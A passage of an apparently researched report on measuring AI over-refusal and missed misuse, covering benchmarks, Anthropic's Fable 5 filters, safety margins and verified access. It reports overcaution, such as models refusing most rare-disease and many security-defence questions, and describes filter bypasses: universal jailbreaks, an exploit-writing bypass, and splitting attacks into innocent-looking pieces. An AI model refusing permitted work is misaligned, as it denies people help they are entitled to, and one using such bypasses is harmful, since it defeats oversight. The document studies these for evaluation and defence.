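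The ranking also depends on which prompts count as dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 when the openly harmful prompts replace the dual-use ones. One of the dual-use prompts asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. If such requests are legitimate, refusing them is an error. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use prompts because they are harder to tell from benign ones, but acknowledge that only independent experts could establish which of the borderline refusals were warranted.

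### Partial answers and disputed labels

Many replies are neither answers nor refusals, so *OR-Bench* (2024) calls refusal "a false binary". In RefusalBench, the models refused 20% of benign prompts on average, but the figure rises to 38% if replies that left out substantial parts of the answer are counted as refusals.

Studies define refusal differently. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), on mental health conversations, counts a reply that steers the user to another topic as a refusal. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, counts only replies that explicitly decline and give no useful information. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) instructed an AI judge to treat partly refused and overcautious replies as "pseudo-compliance" instead of real answers. The judge agreed well with human reviewers, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

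The term "over-refusal" can cover opposite mistakes. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests models that check treatment recommendations for cancer patients, and defines "clinical over-refusal" as failing to label a recommendation "partially supported" when that label is correct. This definition includes wrongly calling the recommendation fully supported, which is too lenient rather than too strict.

A partial answer to a dangerous request may be a partial failure to block misuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64% of the dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues point out that such an answer could be a full protocol with a disclaimer or a harmless change of subject, and they have not yet studied which is more common.

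Labels can be wrong as well. Yang and colleagues had three people check a tenth of their audio samples. By majority vote, the reviewers judged 95.3% of the samples labeled harmless to be harmless, so a model that agreed with them exactly would still show an over-refusal rate of about 5%. An error of that size hardly matters for a model that refuses 66%, but it would make a comparison between models at 1% and 3% meaningless. Test designers could drop every disputed prompt, as the American Heart Association set no goal for disputed heart rhythms.

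### Why rates in real use are far lower

One AI classifier refuses about 0.05% of requests from real users. Opus 5 and its filter refused 23.6% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, over 400 times that rate. These are different systems, but a single system could easily produce both rates.

Test designers pick prompts that models are likely to get wrong. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, and models rarely refuse most of them. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) examined how two models represent the prompts internally and found that the full set is close to ordinary harmless requests, while the hard set of about 1,000 is closer to harmful ones.

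If one harmless request in 1,000 resembled the hard prompts, and a system refused 23.6% of those requests and no other harmless ones, its false refusal rate in real use would be 0.024%. The rate also varies widely between test sets, depending on their mix of prompts. Opus 5 declined 0.7% of the harmless prompts in one of Jordan's sets and 28.7% in another, counting both blocks and written refusals.

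When a company measures false refusals in real use, it misses refusals by the model if it counts only its filter's blocks, and it includes correct refusals if it counts every one. Someone has to judge a sample of real requests to separate the correct refusals from the false ones, often without knowing who sent the requests or why. Production traffic is better than a benchmark for estimating how many people the system blocks, but a benchmark is better for testing whether a new version distinguishes difficult cases.

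Real conversations can also show how a refusal affects users. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what users did after a model refused a request with what they did after it answered a nearly identical one, which separates the effect of the refusal from the effect of the topic. The data came from public chat logs covering 15 models. For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to keep using the model. The others showed no clear effect. In one case, users seemed more engaged after a refusal only because persistent people were retrying the same request.

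### Doctors, security defenders and biologists

An average false refusal rate doesn't show which professions are refused more often because their everyday vocabulary sounds dangerous. Okonkwo and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 eight medical tests soon after its release in June 2026. The table shows its refusals on five of the tests.

| Test | Share refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Specialist exam questions (MedXpertQA) | 12.4% |
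| US medical licensing questions (MedQA) | 17.4% |
| Questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 20.0% |
| Questions about images of tissue (PathVQA) | 41.5% |
| Diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms (RareBench) | 99.4% |

Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on the text tests. Most of the licensing questions that Fable 5 refused were about basic science, not patient care. In another test, it refused questions about how drugs act on receptors and how electrical signals travel through the heart, even when the questions included a patient's story. The nurse's question about foxglove is of this kind.

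The refusals also distorted the model's exam results. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, Fable 5 scored 79.7% on the licensing questions, the lowest of the four models. On the questions it answered, it scored 96.6%. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, which suggests that its higher score doesn't come mainly from leaving out hard questions.

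These results are for a model whose filters blocked almost all biology at launch, before Anthropic narrowed them in August. They are weak evidence of how other models treat doctors. In *HealMed*, GPT-5.4 explicitly refused only 0.06% of open-ended medical questions. The older GPT-4o refused none in English, German or Spanish but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, so a very low average refusal rate can hide a higher rate for some groups.

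*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured false refusals in security work, using 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but 34.3% of those to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of those to make a system harder to attack. They refused no requests about reading logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with attacks.

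The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission and 11.6% of the others. People may mention permission mainly when a request sounds alarming, which could explain part of the gap. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of permission and tried the same tasks again, refusals dropped to 13.7%. Attackers often falsely claim to have permission, so models may have learned to refuse more often when a request mentions it.

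The three models in this study date from 2024. The researchers also identified refusals by matching phrases and counted vague, generic advice as refusal, so the 12.2% figure is not comparable with Jordan's judged rates. The differences between tasks are more informative than the total.

When a model runs a chain of design tools for a biologist, one refusal can stop the whole chain. If the model had an independent 2% chance of refusing at each of 20 steps, a third of projects would not finish.

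### Measuring missed misuse

The simplest measure of missed misuse is the share of harmful requests that a system answers, and it too must account for every layer of the system. On HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, Jordan found that Opus 5 itself refused only 59.7%. The filter blocked another 34.6%, so the system answered at most 5.7%.

Within one model, fewer misses often come with more false refusals. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to refuse harmful requests, and the models also refused more requests that were alarming but harmless. After training, two models refused more than 90% of the harmful requests and more than 20% of the harmless ones. The models represented the two kinds of request so similarly that training on one also changed their response to the other.

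The trade-off between false refusals and missed misuse can disappear when different models are compared. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a care robot and found no correlation between wrongly refusing harmless instructions and obeying harmful ones. Some models distinguish the two better, just as a more precise alcohol sensor makes fewer errors of both kinds. Better training can improve this distinction. When Kim and Kim trained a small model on explanations of why a request is harmful, without the usual opening apology, it answered 71% of harmless but alarming prompts instead of 39%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

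The share of harmful requests a model answers doesn't measure how severe the harm could be. A model that occasionally writes an insulting joke and never helps with a weapon is safer than one that does the reverse, even if both answer 1% of harmful requests. Evaluators can weight requests by the harm they might lead to, but this brings back the disputes over rare catastrophes and their probability.

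It also does not show whether the answer gave anyone an ability they could not have got from a textbook or a freely available model. Researchers can study this by giving similar groups of people the same task, some with the AI model and some with only other tools, and comparing their progress. For the most dangerous tasks, researchers have to use harmless substitutes, which may be easier or harder than the real tasks.

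The main difficulty is that someone trying to misuse a model chooses what to send. They can reword a request indefinitely, whereas a drunk driver cannot change how alcohol absorbs infrared light, and testers can list most of the ways to cheat an interlock. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may close the account first, but a 1% miss rate per request could still mean that a much larger share of determined attackers succeed.

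The measured rate therefore depends on the testers as well as the system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between unlike quantities or measure the wrong thing. For example, one team might try each request once while another tries it 100 times and counts any success, which would make the second team's system look far weaker. The rate can also jump when someone publishes a new attack technique, even though the system has not changed. A limit on missed misuse would have to specify the testers' skill, time and access, and the number of attempts allowed per request.

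## How AI developers choose how much to block

Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking the prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer every forbidden question in a test. But Anthropic found that the prototype refused too many harmless queries and used too much computing power, and warned that such a system might not be practical.

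The company published results for an improved version in February 2025. It tried 10,000 machine-written attacks on a Claude model, and 86% succeeded without the classifiers but 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for real users by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals is about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, few enough that chance could explain it. In a public challenge the same month, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

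### Screening everything and refusing little

The next version, from January 2026, works in two stages. While the model writes, a small program called a probe scores the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word, for signs of dangerous content. If the score is high enough, a larger classifier also examines the exchange. Anthropic tested this system on a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the system would have refused about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe escalated.

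An invented example shows how a second stage can reduce both errors. Suppose users send a million harmless requests and 1,000 dangerous ones.

| System | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| One filter that flags 1% of harmless and 95% of dangerous requests | 10,000 | 50 |
| A cheap first stage that flags 5% of harmless and 99% of dangerous requests, used alone | 50,000 | 10 |
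| The same first stage, followed by a better filter that blocks 1% of the harmless and 97% of the dangerous requests it receives | 500 | 40 |

The first stage can flag requests very readily because its false alarms use computing time instead of causing refusals. The second stage can be large and accurate because it processes only about one request in 20. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this escalation to passing a case to a manager. But the second stage never receives the ten dangerous requests that the first stage misses, so the first stage's threshold for flagging has to be low.

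The new system also evaluates each answer together with the question. An answer that uses an innocent code word for a chemical may look harmless without the request that set up the code. The probe and the larger classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so combining their scores cancels some errors.

Anthropic compared four designs, including a rebuilt version of the older system. In the table, a serious bypass is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

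| Design | Real requests refused | Serious bypasses found | Computing cost, relative to the older system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% |
| One large classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 150% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 28% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% |

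Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. Compared with the rebuilt older system, the drop is only about a third. The final design also refuses about 40% more requests than the two-stage version without a probe, but it needs an eighth as much computation. The amount of computation therefore influenced the choice, along with the two kinds of error.

The evidence that the final design resists attacks better than the older system is weaker than the table suggests. If the two were equally easy to bypass, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Skilled testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version that has no probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

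In several comparisons, Anthropic set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. This resembles the Neyman-Pearson approach, with 0.1% as the cap on refusals.

### The safety margin

The 0.05% figure comes from a filter that covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few users ask about. The filters on Claude Fable 5 cover much of cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic set them to block some requests that it considers probably harmless.

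Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the company's safety margin with a diagram that ranks requests from clearly safe to clearly harmful. A filter makes mistakes near its boundary, so if the boundary lay exactly where requests become dangerous, some dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic therefore moves the boundary towards the safe end, and the distance it moves is the margin. For Fable 5, the company made this margin much larger than in any previous launch.

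Blocking a margin of probably harmless requests also protects against deliberate attacks. Many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the point where the system starts refusing. If the margin is wide, such a user reaches only requests that are probably harmless, and needs a much better technique to reach the dangerous ones. But honest users are refused whenever they ask a question inside the margin, whether or not anyone is attacking.

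After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity filters use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised tests that break into a client's network, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
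| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Blocks in the top two categories count as correct, so the company could reduce its false positive rate by moving a type of request into one of them, even though this would help no one.

Outsiders could use the cost-ratio rule to calculate how Anthropic weighs the two errors if they knew the chance that a request in the margin is harmful, but the company describes that chance only as "small".

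### Launching with almost all biology blocked

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to selected partners, but adds filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competing model. When a filter triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The filters triggered in under 5% of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that they were stricter than ideal.

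In biology, Anthropic did not try to separate most good requests from bad ones. It later gave two reasons. First, Fable 5 could give malicious users abilities they could not find elsewhere, and skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Legitimate research can also look dangerous, such as when scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Second, waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

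Suppose, for illustration, that one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that getting an answer from the weaker model costs an honest user $1. Blocking all biology requests is then worthwhile if a missed dangerous request does more than about $100,000 of harm on average. That would be true if one missed dangerous request in 10 million led to a $1 trillion attack. If the average cost to an honest user were $100, one in 100,000 would have to lead to such an attack. Sending blocked requests to the weaker model therefore makes a very broad filter much easier to defend than refusing them outright would.

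Whether users were worse off also depends on the baseline. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than on the day before the launch, but was worse off than a novelist who could use the new model freely. Anthropic's argument about timing uses the first comparison, while many complaints used the second.

Critics objected mainly that the filters were imprecise. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi considered Fable 5 obviously the best model but called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found the model refused almost 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. At that rate, the filter was detecting a question's subject and hardly distinguishing safe questions from dangerous ones.

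The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a complaint from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, about the model switching in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some users said the switch could happen on their first message, before they had asked anything about biology. One possible cause is that the filters also check files and stored memory, so a disease researcher's project folder might trigger them whatever the message says.

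### The bypass and the export controls

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

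The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a way past Fable 5's filters. With their technique, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only its safety margin and had unlocked no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

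Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

According to Anthropic's account of the bypass, the new classifier is hard to justify by the misuse it prevents, because anyone it stops can get the same help from a weaker model, while programmers face more false refusals. But the company now also had to consider that another missed detection could lead to another suspension. The first suspension kept users from Fable 5 for 19 days. If usage was steady, they lost as many sessions as the launch filters would have interrupted in more than a year, although they could still use Opus 4.8 in both cases.

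The government's caution is easier to defend given what it knew on June 12. Fable 5 was three days old, and officials had a report of a bypass but not yet the results of two weeks of joint testing. If the technique had enabled serious attacks, waiting for those results could have allowed irreversible harm.

But the government acted only in response to a missed detection, and it set no limit on false refusals when it let the model return. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to new models, share information about bypasses, do joint research and work towards a common security standard, but none of these commitments limits how many harmless requests the filters may block. A developer in this position has a strong reason to widen its safety margin, even if the extra false refusals annoy customers, because too many missed detections could take its product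 off the market.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks could reduce that pressure, because a government that used it might not suspend a model over a minor bypass. The scale has five levels of severity, based on how much a technique adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would belong there. The scale has no counterpart for the harm from false refusals.

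Days after Fable 5 returned, some users reported that it performed worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) says that outside testing found the model itself unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Frequent false refusals looked to those users like a less capable model.

### Narrowing the biology filter

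On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, and Anthropic then retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The classifier now allows many more questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but still blocks those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, a stronger fallback than Opus 4.8.

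If the new classifier is right to allow those requests, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were false refusals. The old filter's predictive value in biology was therefore at most 15%, and probably much lower, since some of the remaining fallbacks are false refusals too.

A drop this large could come from a more accurate filter, a higher threshold or both. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving to allow more requests, and the company says the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. It also says the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The announcement gives no rate of missed detections before or after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from accepting more risk.

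The update suggests that Anthropic had not much changed how it weighed misuse against false refusals. In August it still argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and it continued to block professional drug development. The main change was that Anthropic could now identify many harmless questions that the launch filter had blocked along with the rest of biology.

### Refusal rates since September

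Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. The *System Card* (2026) reports that it has fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking, as the cost-ratio rule would recommend when a missed detection becomes more harmful. At the same time, it began allowing all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. It still blocks looking for them in compiled programs, a technique more often used by attackers. Less than three months earlier, the government had restricted Fable 5 over a bypass that let the model find vulnerabilities.

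The system card also reports refusals by the models themselves, without the extra filters. Anthropic tested each model on harmful and harmless prompts about sensitive subjects in seven languages, both with no standing instructions and with those it uses on claude.ai, its consumer site.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered unsafely, no instructions | Harmless prompts refused, no instructions | Harmful prompts answered unsafely, claude.ai | Harmless prompts refused, claude.ai |
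|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |

For every model, the claude.ai instructions reduce unsafe answers and increase false refusals. If one request in 1,000 on these subjects were harmful, Fable 5.1 would make about 70 more false refusals for each unsafe answer the instructions prevented. That may be a good trade for advice about suicide and a poor one for milder subjects, so a single average isn't enough to judge whether the instructions are too strict.

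These low rates do not cover the filters that caused most of the complaints about Fable 5. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. paddo reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity filters triggering on tasks unrelated to hacking. The false positive problem was greatest in cybersecurity. As of September, Anthropic's help page lists biology, distillation and AI development as the areas where its false positive rates were lowest. To deter coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests in those three areas even when it blocks them before any answer, so a user can pay for a false refusal.

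A wider margin cannot stop every kind of misuse. Contractors spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known software attacks. According to Anthropic, they never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they succeeded with help from a weaker model, after asking Fable 5.1 for pieces that each looked defensive or educational. If Anthropic tried to prevent this by judging single requests, it would have to refuse those pieces even to people who need them for ordinary work.

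Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) keeps the same division between a filtered model for everyone and a less restricted one for approved organisations. It also notes that the programmes through which organisations can apply for access have recently expanded.

Anthropic notes that OpenAI has also described a two-stage filter. OpenAI's first stage checks only whether a conversation is about biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of an attack.

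GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, refused 91.5% of attempts to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones, but gives no rate for either. Before the release, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). These results do not cover Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

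OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This follows from the cost-ratio rule if flagged users' requests are more likely to be dangerous. Suppose the chance that a request is dangerous is one in 10,000 when it comes from an ordinary user and one in 100 when it comes from a flagged one. A developer with a threshold of one in 1,000 should answer the first user and refuse the second. Most people get fewer false refusals this way, but someone OpenAI flags by mistake may get them repeatedly, like the driver whose unusual blood-to-breath ratio makes every reading too high.

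Jordan's test and RefusalBench both suggest that Google blocks less than either company. Google may think missed misuse does less harm, believe its models add less to what an attacker can already do, or rely more on measures taken after the model answers, such as closing accounts. Any of these would produce the same low refusal rate. Both tests predate Gemini 4.

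## Retests, overrides, fallbacks and verified access

A false refusal that clears after ten seconds does less harm than one that lasts all night, so the acceptable rate depends on what happens after a refusal. A good remedy reduces the harm from each false refusal, but most remedies also help some people whom the system was right to block.

### A second breath test

One way to reduce false refusals is to test again. Allen and colleagues consider a car that retests a driver whose breath reading is above 0.08 and blocks them only if the second reading is also above 0.08. If the two tests are independent, their false positive rates multiply. The table applies this to the DADSS prototype.

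| | One test | Two tests |
|---|---|---|
| False stops per million drives | 700 | 0.07% × 0.07% × 1,000,000 = 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | 91.6% | 91.6% × 91.6% = 84% |
| Deaths prevented a year | 10,992 | 10,069 |

Across 227 billion trips a year, false stops would fall from about 159 million to about 111,000, but 923 more people would die. If each death is valued at $14.1 million, the retest is worthwhile when a false stop costs more than about $82.

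Averaging the two readings instead reduces both kinds of error. If a sensor wrongly stops 10% of drivers at 0.07 and misses 10% of those at 0.09, requiring two positive readings cuts the false stops to 1% but raises the misses to 19%. Averaging two readings cuts both to about 3.5%.

### When the same cause spoils both tests

The fall from 700 to 0.5 happens only if a driver who wrongly fails the first test is no more likely than anyone else to fail the second. But if a passenger has spilled a drink, the vapour is still there for the second test, and a sensor that always reads too high affects both tests.

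Suppose one false stop in ten has a lasting cause of this kind. Then 70 of the 700 drivers fail both tests, and the retest clears nearly all the other 630. The retest therefore reduces false stops tenfold, to about 70 per million, instead of 1,400-fold. If half have a lasting cause, about 350 per million remain.

Multiplying the failure rates also leaves out another shared cause, the driver's own alcohol level. With the scatter that the prototype's results imply, a driver at 0.078 would fail 45% of single tests and 20% of double ones. Across all lawful drivers, assuming drives are spread evenly within each alcohol group, double testing would leave about 195 false stops per million, roughly 400 times the calculated 0.5. Fewer than 923 lives would be lost, because drivers far over the limit would fail nearly every test.

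Even so, the retest is most helpful to drivers well below the limit whose first reading was high by chance. It is little help to the man coming off his night shift if sanitiser is still evaporating from his hands. Waiting 15 minutes might help him, but it wouldn't fix a biased sensor, which would have to be repaired or replaced with a different kind.

### Emergency overrides

An override lets the driver go despite a positive reading. Unlike a retest, it can also help when the reading is correct, in cases that even a perfect sensor would block. Someone who has had several drinks at home may have to flee a wildfire, and a driver stranded in freezing weather may be safer driving slowly to shelter than staying put. A farmer over the limit may only want to move a truck out of a barn on private land.

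The car cannot check whether there is a fire, so a drunk driver who wants to go home can press the same button. Of every million drives, the prototype would wrongly block about 700 and correctly block about 5,000. If a false stop costs $50 and a missed detection $136, an override that let every wrongly blocked driver through would cost more than it saved if more than about 5% of the correctly blocked drivers also used it. That calculation leaves out emergencies, in which a single refusal could kill someone.

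Carmakers could restrict the override, but each restriction fails in some cases:

- A speed limit of 30 km/h makes a crash less deadly, but it might be too slow to escape a fire and would be dangerous on a motorway.
- One use a year would cover most emergencies. It would not help a driver whose sensor fails every Friday.
- An override that works only on private land needs location data and an accurate map, and the car has to do something when it reaches the public road.
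- A telephone operator could ask what is happening, but only where there is a signal, and the call would send information about the driver's alcohol reading out of the car.

The EU lets drivers override speed assistance by pressing the accelerator. This override is easier to justify because speed assistance does not act on signs that the driver is unfit to make the decision.

### Warnings and reduced speed

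A car can also respond in milder ways than blocking the driver. In its January 2024 notice, NHTSA listed the choice of response among the unsolved problems and pointed out that the right response depends on the impairment. An alert may help a distracted or drowsy driver pay attention again, but a warning about alcohol works only if the driver decides not to drive, and alcohol impairs that decision.

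Weak responses can still be worthwhile because they inconvenience sober drivers little. In the example used to compare thresholds, lowering the blocking threshold from 0.08 to 0.06 was worthwhile only if a false stop cost less than about $16, which is unlikely. If the car only warned drivers between those thresholds, and one in ten of the extra drunk drivers it detected heeded the warning, the break-even cost of a false warning would be $1.60. A chime that a sober driver can ignore may cost less than that. A carmaker could therefore reasonably warn at 0.06 and block at 0.08, accepting far more false warnings than false blocks.

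Allen and colleagues also mention sending a message to a designated driver, which involves someone with better judgement but discloses the reading to them. Limiting the car's speed is a measure between a warning and a block. A car at 30 km/h has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 60 km/h, and a wrongly restricted driver can still get home. A speed limit suits city streets better than fast roads, where a very slow car is a hazard.

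### Rewording a blocked request

In AI, the closest equivalent to a retest is trying again, but resending the same words to the same filter is a poor one because whatever triggered the block is still there. A new message may also be blocked if the old one stays in the conversation. Anthropic warns Fable 5 users that the original request can trigger the filter again, and suggests editing it before retrying. Editing the request won't help if the trigger was a file or stored memory that the user hasn't noticed.

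Rewording makes the attempts more independent, but this helps attackers too. A car with a retest blocks only after two positive readings, whereas a chatbot user needs just one wording to get through. Suppose a filter blocks 20% of the wordings of an honest question and allows 5% of the wordings of a dangerous one. After three independent tries, the honest user has a 99% chance of an answer and the attacker has a 14% chance, which rises to 64% after 20 tries. A developer can count blocked attempts and restrict accounts that keep trying, but an honest user who keeps rewording a question looks much like an attacker.

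### Falling back to a weaker model

A fallback avoids this problem by giving honest users something useful without another attempt to pass the filter. Fable 5 users see a notice that an Opus model has answered instead. An honest user then loses only the difference between the two answers. That difference may be small for the nurse asking about foxglove, but it may be most of the answer's value for a biologist designing a molecule.

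If a fallback harms users a tenth as much as a refusal, the cost-ratio rule allows the developer to block at roughly a tenth of the probability of danger that would justify a refusal. But this holds only if the weaker model cannot give dangerous help. Opus has its own safeguards, so it can also refuse the request.

One block can also affect more than one answer, because after a switch the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. In a conversation of 40 requests, a false positive on the tenth could send 31 requests to the weaker model but would count as only one block.

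Businesses that use Fable 5 through its developer interface (API) get no fallback unless they set one up. A blocked request returns a success code and a field with the reason the model stopped. A program that ignores that field might treat an empty or unfinished reply as a complete answer.

### Appeal to a person

A human reviewer can consider evidence that a filter lacks, such as a contract for a security test. In an approval email published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic tells a security customer that staff will review a specific block if the customer reports it on a form as a suspected false positive. Other users can send feedback, which Anthropic uses to improve its filters, but its help page does not offer them a decision on their own blocked request.

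Human review is too slow for the nurse and too expensive to offer every user. If a service wrongly refused 1.25 million messages a day, users appealed 1% of those refusals and each review took five minutes, it would need about 130 reviewers working eight hours a day. The reviewers would also have to read the conversations, which may contain patients' details or a company's secrets. Appeals make more sense for people who repeatedly need the same kind of help, because one decision can prevent many later refusals.

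### Verified access for security defenders and biologists

Verified access gives approved users a more permissive filter in advance. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
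| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, they must also carry out background checks and show evidence of their work, such as a testing accreditation. A small firm without an accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent client reference or report. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

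These controls exist partly because an approved account is valuable to a thief. Approval also reduces members' privacy, because Anthropic keeps their data by default to look for misuse, with exemptions for some organisations. Approved users may still get false refusals, and Anthropic can withdraw their access at its sole discretion.

Biologists have similar programmes. Anthropic now offers life science professionals more permissive filters, which were not yet available when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, which must prove their identity and explain their research. They must also have a named person responsible for insider threats, report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over a use of their access that breaks the terms. A university with a legal department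 can accept these conditions more easily than a two-person start-up can.

OpenAI has offered GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model, to eligible organisations worldwide since September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). But a separate academic plan, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, is open only to laboratories at US universities.

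There is little evidence on how well verification works. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for testing defences with a Mythos model, began with about 50 participants and added 150 organisations in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). For the current programme, Anthropic mentions high demand but doesn't give the number of applicants, approvals or mistaken rejections. In the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), a researcher describes being blocked in the morning and approved three hours later, but one quick approval is little evidence of how many honest applicants are rejected. The researcher thought the block was right, and suspected that Anthropic favours people with public work tied to an organisation.

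Verification can also approve the wrong people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. These cases show why a degree and a laboratory address are not enough, though they do not prove that the scientists meant harm.

### Honest users who cannot prove who they are

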